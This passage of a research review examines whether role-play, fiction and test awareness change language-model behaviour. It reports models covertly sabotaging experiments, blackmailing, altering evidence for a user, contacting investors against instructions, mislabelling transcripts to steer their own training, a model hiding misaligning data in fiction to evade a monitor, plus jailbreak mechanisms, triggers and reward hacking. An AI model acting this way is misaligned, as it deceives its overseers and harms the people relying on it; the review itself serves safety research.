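Gemini also mentioned a possible evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs, more than any other model. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs (58%) and in four of the other eight (50%). With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals are about 32–81% and 22–78%, so the comparison could easily have missed a large effect in either direction. Lynch and colleagues think both the suspicion and the sabotage might come from Gemini recognizing the scenario as a test, whether or not it says so.

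In another scenario, a founder who had paid himself $35,000 while closing his company asked an agent to help hide the payment from investors. DeepSeek V4 altered records that could serve as evidence in all 20 runs, Grok 4.3 in 19, and GPT-5.5 in 13. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. In one of its other runs, GPT-5.5 warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop. In a third scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 coached a hesitant employee to disclose confidential information about a misleading safety claim. No model leaked such information itself in more than three of 20 runs.

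The remaining study experimentally varied what models were told about the consequences of their answers. Claude models read transcripts in which another Claude model refused an instruction, and had to label whether that model had complied. The correct answer was always "no". When told that answering "no" would help train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told that answering "yes" would have that effect, it gave the wrong label only 3.3% of the time.

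The transcripts and the correct answer were the same in both conditions, so the stated consequence caused the difference. This fits poorly with the idea that models treat artificial tasks as games without real consequences. Opus 4.8 behaved as though its labels would have real effects and was dishonest for that reason, which is nearly the opposite of desensitization. Some models also suspected manipulation. In one transcript, Opus 4.7 wrote that the setup was designed to manipulate its training and that it should push back.

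### What test results can predict

These findings mean that an alignment test can be wrong in either direction. Let *r* be a model's rate of misconduct when it takes a situation to be real, *s* its rate when it suspects a safety test and *p* its rate when it sees a puzzle or simulation. If it suspects a safety test in a share *a* of the runs and sees a puzzle or simulation in a share *b*, the test will measure

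*T* = (1 − *a* − *b*)*r* + *as* + *bp*.

If the deployed model takes almost every situation to be real, the test's error is

*T* − *r* = *a*(*s* − *r*) + *b*(*p* − *r*).

Suppose that *r* is 10%, *s* is 2% and *p* is 40%. A test that looks like a safety test in 80% of runs and like a puzzle in 5% will measure 5.1%, about half the true rate. If those shares are 20% and 50%, it will measure 23.4%. If they are 60% and 16%, the two errors happen to cancel and it will measure the true rate of 10%.

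Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test doesn't solve the problem, because the model may have had suspicions in the remaining runs that it didn't write down, and those runs may differ from the discarded ones in other ways. Deployed models also sometimes mistake real situations for simulations. In 2026, some called the live internet a simulation. Explicit reasoning of this kind seems rare in ordinary use. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies, and none of the confirmed cases showed awareness of the deployment setting.

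*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two reasons a model might behave differently in tests and in real use. It may react to superficial features of a test, or it may use signs of a test to pursue different objectives in different settings. More varied tests should help with the first problem. The second is harder, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will give the same results on every test it detects as a model that always behaves well.

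A model might also misbehave in a test to please the testers. Gemini's reasoning sometimes fits this, as when it wrote that in many such exercises the goal is for the AI to blackmail the user. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) offers some indirect support. Steering GPT-OSS-20B with features related to sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) increased evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with features related to scheming. This links sycophancy to evaluation awareness, but it doesn't show that any particular act of blackmail was meant to please the testers.

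If Gemini thought it was solving a puzzle, its blackmail is weaker evidence of what it would do to a real executive. But the DeepMind team is right not to treat this as exoneration. Real work includes many situations that feel like puzzles, such as when a locked file keeps a coding agent from finishing a task. A model that looks for clever ways around the rules in those situations could do real damage even if its attitude toward harm hasn't changed.

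### An experiment that could settle the cause

The missing experiment would randomly assign what a model believes about its situation while keeping the task, tools and opportunities for harm the same. One group of runs would get evidence that the setting is real. Other groups would get evidence that it is a safety test, a test of ability or a simulation without consequences, and a control group would get irrelevant text of the same length. Judges would score the actions without seeing the model's reasoning, so that it couldn't affect the ethics score.

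It would be better to vary incidental details, such as file names, dates or the amount of irrelevant clutter on a server, than to tell the model that it is solving a puzzle, which it might take as permission to break the rules. Researchers would also need to measure whether the model's beliefs changed, because those details might not convince it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the plausibility of the task affected evaluation awareness more than the realism of the scenario did, which suggests concentrating on the task's plausibility.

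Suppose such details raise the share of runs in which the model sees a puzzle from 10% to 60%, and misconduct rises from 10% to 25%. If the details affect behaviour only by changing that belief, the estimated effect of the belief is

(25 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 0.30,

or 30 percentage points among the runs in which the details changed the model's mind. The assumption could fail, for example if a cluttered server also makes the task harder. Editing the chain of thought partway through a run would provide a second check, because the model would already have seen the same files and reached the same point. If both methods gave similar answers, the belief would be a much more likely cause than an excuse.

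Experiments would best start from situations in which deployed models had already misbehaved. The DeepMind team found it very hard to provoke surprising misconduct without drama or some other unnatural element. Its most convincing cases began with behaviour reported from real use, but these often had innocent explanations, such as ambiguous instructions or poor judgment. An experiment built on such cases would probably produce less misconduct than the blackmail scenario and need many more runs, but its results would be better evidence about ordinary use.

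## Measurements inside the model: whether harm is still recognized

A desensitized person reacts less to violence than before. The nearest parallel in a model would be a weaker internal response to a harmful request. But a model may also comply with a harmful request framed as a story even though its internal response to the harm is as strong as ever.

To tell these apart, researchers can read the model's activations, which are lists of numbers inside the network. Probes for evaluation awareness use them too. In the weakest sense, a model registers harm if its activations differ between harmful and harmless requests. The finding is stronger if that difference also affects the model's behavior.

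### Projecting an activation onto a direction

In a small model such as Llama 3 8B, each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers. Suppose there were only two, and that harmful requests averaged (4, 3) while harmless ones averaged (1, −1). The difference between the averages is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and dividing by that length gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). To project an activation onto this direction, multiply the matching numbers and add the results. A new request with the activation (5, 2) scores

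0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6.

The harmful examples average 4.8 along this direction and the harmless ones average −0.2, so the new request looks harmful by this measure. But its score shows only that the request resembles the harmful examples. If those examples were also blunter than the harmless ones, the direction partly measures bluntness.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found a direction of this kind that largely controlled whether chat models refused. Suppressing it made the models answer harmful requests from a set of 100, nearly all of which they normally refused, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. Steering along any of them still produced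 much the same trade-off between refusing more and refusing too much.

A model could have one signal for the harm in a request and another for the decision to decline. The refusal direction therefore needn't also represent harm, though researchers often assumed it did.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argued that models have separate signals for whether a request is harmful and whether to refuse it. They read activations at the end of the user's request and again at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that precede the reply. Cases where the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one let them tell the two signals apart. In those cases, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful at the end of the request, and by whether the model went on to refuse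 at the end of the prompt.

The researchers acknowledge that, contrary to their interpretation, both groupings could reflect the model's view of harm, because a model that answers a harmful request may have misjudged it by the end of the prompt. To test this, they followed harmless requests with a question about whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though this makes models refuse harmless requests. This is better evidence than the groupings because it shows that the harmfulness direction influences the model's judgment of harm and the refusal direction mostly doesn't.

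Jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal overall, but for some of them the harm signal stayed high. Zhao and colleagues used the harm signal to build a detector, which correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks when run on the model Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, correctly classified 17.8%. However, *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the answer begins.

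Zhao and colleagues also found that the harm signal remained largely unchanged after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful requests. So a model can still register harm even after a lasting loss of refusals. Studies of desensitization therefore can't rely on an intact harm signal alone to show that a model is unaffected.

### What role-play does to the two signals

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* looked for the same separation under role-play. Let *r* be the average difference in activations between harmful requests and their harmless twins when both are plain, and *d* the same difference when both are inside a role-play. The study scores how much of the original difference remains as

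*ρ* = (*d* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*).

A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remains along that direction. With *r* = (3, 4) from the example above, a role-play difference of (2.4, 3.2) would score 0.8.

When role-play led three models to answer requests they otherwise refused, the score over the words of the request was still 0.75 to 0.80, but the score at the start of the reply was only 0.09 to 0.14. When the models refused despite the role-play, the score at the start of the reply was 0.26 to 0.30. This is consistent with a model registering the harm but not acting on it. Removing the standard assistant instruction from the role-play prompts can't explain the whole pattern, because Gemma also showed it and had no such instruction in either condition.

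Restoring the faded difference brought refusals back, and at the best settings it did so in every case. The researchers chose those settings using the same requests they tested, so that figure is too favourable. They also tried to undo the effect of the fictional scenario alone, and tested this on new requests. Harmful answers fell, but refusals of harmless requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. A model that refuses nearly everything will also refuse harmful requests, so these results show that the activations influence refusal, but not that the edits restored any judgment about harm.

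Gradual attacks over several turns seem to work differently. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied five conversations that had ended in a harmful answer. They kept that answer fixed and varied how much of the preceding conversation they gave the model. The more they included, the less harmful the answer looked in the model's activations.

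In gradual conversations, the model appears to register less harm, which is closer to what desensitization would predict. But the results were nearly identical when the whole conversation was sent as a single user message. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the earlier answers appearing to be the model's own, as it should if complying with earlier requests were desensitizing the model. A simpler explanation is that role-play states the harmful request openly, whereas a gradual conversation may never state it in one place. The study covers only Llama 3 8B and a hardened version of it.

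### The default assistant character

Role-play also changes which character the model plays. Developers train chat models to speak as one character, a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open-weight models answer the same questions as themselves and as 275 other characters, from consultants to ghosts. They subtracted each model's average activation in character from its average activation as the assistant, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Steering activations away from the assistant end made the models adopt roles more fully. For example, Qwen 3 32B normally still described itself as a language model when told to play an economist, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo.

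Playing a character may affect a model's internal features differently from writing about one. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that a small Gemma model kept a core of assistant-related features when it played a janitor or a dog, but not when it wrote characters in a story. The prompts contained emotional remarks and stories and did not test refusal, so it is unknown whether this difference matters for safety.

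A model's character can also shift without any request for role-play. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, Lu and colleagues found that models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of the AI's own nature. In one such discussion, Qwen encouraged a user's delusions about AI sentience even after the user said their family was worried.

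Lu and colleagues conclude that the user's latest message affects where a reply falls on the axis more than the model's earlier position does, so the movement doesn't look like a steady buildup. The content of that message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Earlier conversation also shapes what a user writes next, though. The movement can also reverse. Qwen, playing a broker who dealt in insider information, consistently gave unethical advice at first. After a run of ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the reruns.

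To test whether position on the axis predicts harm, the researchers began 2,750 conversations with a role and an unrelated question, then asked 440 harmful questions after each. The position of the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful answers that followed at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for 15 to 27% of the variation. Harmful answers very rarely followed replies near the assistant end. Further away, the rate depended heavily on the character. For example, an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

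Lu and colleagues then limited the movement with a method they call activation capping. If *h* is an activation, *v* the direction and *τ* a floor, the method replaces *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0).

A floor of 2 raises an activation that scores 0.6 to 2 and leaves one that scores 4.6 unchanged. In Qwen and Llama, such a floor cut harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Qwen could still play the broker, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused.

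Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded 65 to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the same kinds of questions asked plainly. A 60% cut from 80% would leave 32%, so capping removes only part of the effect of the framing. The researchers also chose the best of many settings using the same tests that measured the result, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is. Still, a change of character accounts for a good part of the harmful answers, and the model becomes cautious again when its usual character is restored.

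### Why these readings can mislead

A probe that appears to detect harm might only be tracking words. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect malicious prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts from familiar datasets, but on new datasets their accuracy sometimes fell close to zero. The researchers then replaced the harmful content of prompts but kept the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes classified only 8 to 37% of these prompts as harmless.

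This weakens the role-play result, because the words of the harmful request remain inside the story, and a high score over them could partly reflect phrasing. Matching each request with a harmless one on the same topic reduces the problem, but the researchers wrote the harmless requests themselves and no one independently checked them. Zhao and colleagues' question about harm is less vulnerable because it tests how the signal affects the model's judgment.

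More recent probes handle unfamiliar prompts better, but not necessarily because they detect harm. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) improved detection by adding an instruction to classify the prompt and then reading the activations. In two of three models, the labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

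A direction's meaning can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true answers from false ones. After a conversation about AI consciousness, true and false answers on that subject swapped positions along the direction, while answers about basic science mostly kept theirs. A similar direction for ethics reversed when the user declared "opposite day" and the conversation included a few reversed answers.

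When the model played both sides of an argument, the readings switched with the side. This suggests that the readings follow the role being played and that the model hasn't lost its knowledge. Two science-fiction stories, clearly presented as stories, had much weaker effects, which is mildly reassuring about labelled fiction, though neither story was about violence. These results also give another reason for caution about Bullwinkel and colleagues' result, because they trained their probes on single exchanges, and the readings may not mean the same thing late in a conversation.

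Steering experiments have a different weakness. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured 67 behaviours in three small models and found that steering one typically changed 22 to 33 others. Random directions had almost no effect, so the disturbance from editing the model does not by itself explain these changes. Increased refusal after steering may therefore be a side effect rather than a restored response to harm.

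Most of these measurements come from models with 4 to 14 billion weights, and even the largest model Lu and colleagues tested had only 70 billion. In Lampinen and colleagues' study, representations changed more in larger models and hardly at all in the smallest, so results from small models may understate what happens in the models people mostly use.

### Measuring before and after exposure

These experiments mostly compare framed prompts with plain ones, or early points in a conversation with later ones. A test for desensitization would measure both refusals and internal activity before and after a model is trained on violent fiction or given stored memories of it. Repeating the internal measurements over one long conversation would test for erosion.

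Researchers would record how often the model refuses, whether its responses mention that a request could cause harm, its position on the Assistant Axis, and how far apart harmful requests and their harmless counterparts lie along the harmfulness and refusal directions. Suppose the gap along the harmfulness direction falls from 5.0 to 3.5 after violent fiction, but only to 4.5 in a control copy given harmless fiction. The violence then accounts for a drop of 1.0, a fifth of the original gap. If the model also refused less often and mentioned possible harm less often, this would be good evidence that it had become less responsive to harm. If the gap along the harmfulness direction stayed at 5.0 while the gap along the refusal direction shrank, the model would still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but act on that difference less.

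In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) test models partway through a conversation without disturbing it. They copy a long coding session at several points, ask a test question in each copy, then discard the copy. In 17 of 23 models, the session noticeably changed the style of the answers, for example by making models name a favourite programming language instead of saying they had none. The change usually came early and didn't build up, and its measured size depended heavily on which AI judge scored it. The study measured style, not harm, but the same design would work with harmful requests and measurements of activations.

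Researchers would also need to derive the directions again after the exposure, because a low score along the old direction could mean either that the model registers less harm or that it now represents harm along a different direction. A shift in activations also wouldn't prove that it caused a change in behaviour. In *Social Priors* (2026), four fine-tuned models had moved away from the assistant end of the axis, but capping that movement left their trained behaviour in place. Outsiders can't run these checks on the leading commercial models without the developer's help, because they have no access to the activations.

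## Fine-tuning on role-play and fiction

Fine-tuning a chatbot on villain role-play changes its weights, whereas playing villains in deployment does not. Fine-tuning experiments can therefore test whether training on fictional harm affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. The change may stay within the kind of material the model trained on, extend to settings that resemble it, or extend to settings that have nothing obvious in common with it.

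### Insecure code and the reason for writing it

The best-known case of fine-tuning on a narrow task causing harmful behavior in unrelated areas involves programming rather than fiction. In 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant's answer contained a security flaw without a warning. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) reports that the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also praised Nazi ideology, gave illegal advice and said that AIs should enslave humans, in reply to harmless questions unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original GPT-4o's. The rate for GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning was about 50%.

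Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code. To find its cause, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same code but changed the users' messages to ask for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did one trained on secure code.

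The two insecure datasets contained identical assistant answers but differed in the reason for writing the flawed code, so the code alone can't have caused the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters. On their account, an assistant that slips security flaws into an unsuspecting user's program looks malicious, while one that supplies them to a teacher looks helpful, and training makes the model more like whichever assistant the examples imply. Another explanation is that the teaching examples may have required little change to GPT-4o's weights, because it could presumably already write flawed code on request.

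Either explanation suggests that fiction should be fairly safe to train on if the examples include the user's request for it. A novelist who asks for a villain's threats gives the assistant an innocent reason to write them, much as the teacher did.

Emergent misalignment is also different from desensitization. Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code usually still refused explicitly harmful requests, but gave harmful advice to people who hadn't asked for it. Models fine-tuned to accept harmful requests did accept them, but showed no such broad misbehaviour. An experimenter who counted only refusals could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

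### What the standard questions missed

Fine-tuning on the teaching control's examples can produce misalignment that the standard questions barely detect. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and added prompts that resembled the training data, in which the user claimed to be preparing materials for a class and said that the answer would contain no intentional errors. On these prompts, GPT-4.1 trained on the teaching examples gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with close to zero on the standard questions. A copy trained on secure code stayed near zero on both kinds of prompt. GPT-4o showed almost no effect, at 0.3%.

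In GPT-4.1, the innocent reason reduced the misbehaviour and mostly confined it to prompts that mentioned teaching. Those prompts had become a cue for bad behaviour, even when the user didn't want flawed output.

Mixing bad examples with ordinary ones can have a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were poisoned fish dishes and the rest safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but the rate rose to 25.0% when the prompt asked for answers in a code-like template.

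One of their experiments used role-play as the innocent reason. The training data included 90 individually harmless answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When asked its name in the same unusual format as those examples, the trained GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler in 31% of its answers. The researchers then trained ten new copies with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This is a form of inoculation prompting, which tells a model that the unwanted behaviour is permitted during training.

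Seven of the ten copies claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers when the instruction was absent at test time, but nine of the ten did so almost every time when it was present. Other instructions, such as "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the character back in some copies. The role-play label had confined the behaviour, but the models seemed to react to its wording more than to its meaning. This casts doubt on whether labelling fiction in the training data will teach a model to tell fiction from reality.

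### Training a model to be a character

Companies that offer AI companions or game characters often fine-tune a model to play a particular role. In *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), Zhao, Hu and colleagues measured how this affects refusals by fine-tuning a separate copy of Llama 3 8B on dialogue for each of 95 characters. The original model refused 98.46% of a standard set of harmful requests, while the 95 copies refused 74.78% on average.

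The character made a large difference to how often the model refused harmful requests. The copy trained to play Queen Catherine refused 94.0% of them and the one playing Stephen Hawking refused 88.9%. The copy playing the boastful villain Gaston refused only 44.7%, and the one playing Freddy Krueger, the murderer from the *Nightmare on Elm Street* films, refused 23.5%.

These benign characters serve as a rough control group. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even on harmless data, so we would expect any character to weaken them somewhat. But Freddy Krueger's refusal rate was 65 percentage points below Stephen Hawking's, a gap that fine-tuning alone can't explain. This experiment comes closer to showing desensitization than any other on fictional training.

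The experiment still falls short in two respects. If the test prompts included a description of the character, part of the drop would come from that framing and only the rest from training. Also, each copy was trained to play a single character all the time, so its training didn't teach it when to stop acting. A copy playing Freddy Krueger would break character by refusing to help with a crime. A general assistant, which writes a murderer's lines for one user and a cover letter for the next, is trained very differently.

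Losing refusals isn't a necessary price for good acting. Zhao and colleagues developed a method that looks for risky examples in the role-play data. Let *x* be a prompt and *y* the character's reply. The method marks the example as risky if

*P*(*y* | *x*, role, unsafe instructions) > *P*(*y* | *x*, role),

meaning that the original model becomes more likely to write the reply when told to be unsafe as well as to play the role. Training then penalizes the new model for departing from the original's behaviour on those examples. In tests with ten characters, this raised the average refusal rate on the same set of harmful requests from 76.4% to 92.5%, and the copies played their roles about as well as before. When the researchers read the examples marked as risky for Gaston, they found that these were mostly more abrasive and exaggerated than his other lines. A character's manner may therefore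 weaken refusals even if the dialogue never shows him helping with a crime.

Fine-tuning a model to play a character doesn't seem to change much of what it believes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used probes to measure which statements models internally treated as true. Fine-tuning on characters produced fluent performances but shifted these measurements little. Emergent misalignment shifted them broadly, well beyond the harmful subject of the training data. The result for characters fits the idea that a model trained on a character is still acting, though any harmful instructions it gives in character are just as dangerous.

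Training a model on villainous characters can also affect its behavior outside the fiction. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) compared fine-tuning on answers expressing an evil character with fine-tuning on incorrect advice. The evil character produced much stronger and more consistent misalignment, even in response to harmless prompts, and left the model's general abilities intact. The studies' results may differ because some training data presents the villain as a part the model is playing, while other data gives villainous traits to the assistant itself. The studies differ in other ways too, so this is only a guess.

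### Stories as training data

Most of the fiction that models learn from was not written as an assistant's reply. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text can cause emergent misalignment. They first identified internal patterns that grew stronger in four models during harmful fine-tuning. Artificially strengthening some of these patterns made well-behaved models misbehave. They then searched a million web pages for the text that most activated the patterns. The results included fan pages about villains, stories of domination and a lot of sarcastic commentary.

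For three of the models, the researchers cleaned up 1,000 of these pages and used them as the assistant's replies in training. At most 4.58% of the models' later answers were misaligned. For two of the models, they also had an AI write new question-answer pairs based on the same pages. Training on these pairs produced misalignment rates of up to 10.42% in Gemma 3 27B and 10.83% in Gemma 2 9B, the latter with pairs based on the other model's pages. Pairs that an AI wrote from random web pages produced a rate of only 3.96% in Gemma 3 27B, so the villainous content contributed to the effect. The effect was still much weaker than that of deliberately harmful professional advice, which had made 17 to 35% of answers misaligned.

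Vetter and colleagues conclude that human-written text doesn't reliably cause emergent misalignment. I think the evidence for a difference between human-written and AI-written text is weaker than it looks, because the web pages also made the models incoherent, and an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. After training on the pages, 32.08% of Gemma 3 27B's answers were incoherent. Among the rest, the share that were misaligned was

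4.58 / (100 − 32.08) ≈ 6.7%,

compared with about 11.5% after training on the AI-written pairs. For Gemma 2 9B at the same training setting, the figures are 8.6% for its own pages and 7.5% for the pairs based on them, though only about a quarter of its answers after training on the pages were coherent. Betley and colleagues also mention earlier work in which incorrect human-written data did cause broad misalignment, again together with incoherence.

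The more useful distinction may be between text about a villain and text in which the assistant talks like one. Vetter and colleagues suggest that models have already learned the villain character in their original training, and that fine-tuning attaches it to the assistant. A question-and-answer pair in the villain's voice would make that link directly, while a page of fan fiction might not, even if it describes much worse behaviour.

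A deliberate search can find fiction that misaligns a model trained on it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic had Claude write training examples meant to misalign a small research model without alerting an automated monitor. The monitor resembled those the company uses to screen real training data, and Claude could practise against it. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

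This shows that harmful behaviour taught through fiction can spread beyond fiction, at least in a small model. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary fiction has that effect, because Claude was searching for the rare examples that did. The contest was also deliberately one-sided, and the monitor is only one of several defences Anthropic uses. Screening is still a real problem, because a monitor has to let through the many stories about terrible people found in any large collection of human writing, and it may not be able to identify which ones will change an assistant's behaviour.

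### How harmless data can make a trigger

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that harmless data can sometimes make bad examples more effective, so mixing villainous fiction with well-behaved conversation might backfire. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking (getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend), all accompanied by a distinctive instruction. The training had little effect. Even with that instruction in the prompt, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training.

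They then replaced most of the bad examples with ordinary answers to similar tasks, without the instruction. The misalignment rate rose to 15.7% with the instruction and stayed at about 4.5% under a normal prompt. The instruction had become a trigger, a feature of the prompt that brings out the bad behaviour.

The likely explanation is that the bad examples always combined the same kind of task with the same instruction, so either one could have been the cue for the bad behaviour. The ordinary examples showed the task with good behaviour, which left the instruction as the only cue. The researchers demonstrated the same effect with bird names. Some training examples paired one user's name with obsolete bird names from the 1830s. Adding examples that paired other users with modern bird names raised the share of Qwen3-8B's answers to the first user that sounded like a person from the nineteenth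 century from 8.1% to 71.9%.

Clarke and colleagues didn't use fiction, but a fictional label could plausibly become a trigger in the same way. The model would then still refuse harmful requests made without the label but comply more often with those that had it, unless some of the training stories included requests that it should decline even in fiction.

The result also makes it harder to screen data one example at a time, because a set of examples that has almost no effect when tested by itself may produce a trigger as part of a larger collection.

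### Documents and stories about AI

Some fiction in the training data is about AI, and much of it is unflattering. A model that learns from science fiction that AIs lie and seize power may come to expect the same of an AI assistant, the role it will later play. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For some models, about 1% of the training text was invented documents, including research papers, news articles and science fiction, about AIs that behaved either well or badly. The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with a choice between a good and a bad action.

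| Training text about AI | Bad choices, topics covered by the documents | Bad choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Natural amount | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The documents about bad AIs had a small effect, which didn't extend to other topics. A model that picked between the two options at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% may partly reflect weaker preferences rather than a preference for misconduct. The documents about good AIs had a far larger effect, which extended to other topics.

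These models then had the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about good AIs made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the natural amount of text about AIs. The model trained on text about bad AIs did slightly better than the model with the natural amount. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove, in which case exposure to fictional misconduct could occasionally help.

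Training on descriptions of misconduct can make a model more likely to misbehave. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Anthropic models on documents claiming either that Claude often cheats to get a high score or that it never does. None of the documents showed it cheating. The largest model cheated 4.7% of the time before this training, 9.1% after training on documents that said Claude often cheats, and 3.5% after training on documents that said it never does. Realistic later training removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviours, such as deception, but some weaker effects remained. The researchers call the work preliminary, and they used far more text on this subject than a model would normally see.

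Anthropic has also used fiction to improve its models' behaviour. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to reduce blackmail in the staged scenario about an AI facing shutdown. They suspected that Claude was treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acting as AIs usually do in such stories. Claude Sonnet 4 did behave worse in a related scenario about sabotaging research when the AI had a name other than Claude. The researchers therefore trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on clearly fictional stories in which AIs behave admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. In related experiments, the gains lasted through later reinforcement learning.

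This is strong evidence that even clearly labeled fiction can change a model's behavior. But the researchers measured this in another invented scenario, so they haven't shown that the change would carry over to a real office.

The reason for an action mattered here, as it had in the teaching control. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests, which reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Misconduct fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its values. Conversations in which Claude advised users on their own ethical dilemmas worked equally well with much less text, although they hardly resembled the tests.

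### What determines how far behaviour spreads

Harmful behavior most often spread broadly when the assistant itself did something harmful in the training examples and the examples gave no innocent reason for it. Giving an innocent reason, or mixing in enough ordinary examples, usually limited the spread to prompts that shared some feature with the bad examples. The clearest cases of no spread were the models trained on secure code and the models trained on documents about bad AIs, the latter only on topics outside those documents. A finding of no spread is only as reliable as the test used, as GPT-4.1's results on the classroom prompts showed.

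Limited and general spread may also differ only in degree. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close test prompts were to the training data in the original model's internal representations. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that closer prompts always got more evil answers. Betley and colleagues had similarly noticed that their insecure-code models misbehaved more when they had to answer in a code format.

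Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is therefore fundamentally different from a change of character. That may go too far, because Vetter and colleagues strongly changed models' behaviour by adjusting patterns associated with villainous characters. Both could be partly right. Fine-tuning might strengthen a villainous character inside the model, while similarity to the training data might determine which prompts bring it out. If so, after fine-tuning on fiction, the plain requests most likely to produce harmful behaviour would be those that read most like the stories.

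### From small models to large ones

Much of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Zhao and colleagues tested role-play fine-tuning on models with at most 9 billion parameters, and Clarke and colleagues used two models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Balcells Obeso and colleagues also targeted a small research model.

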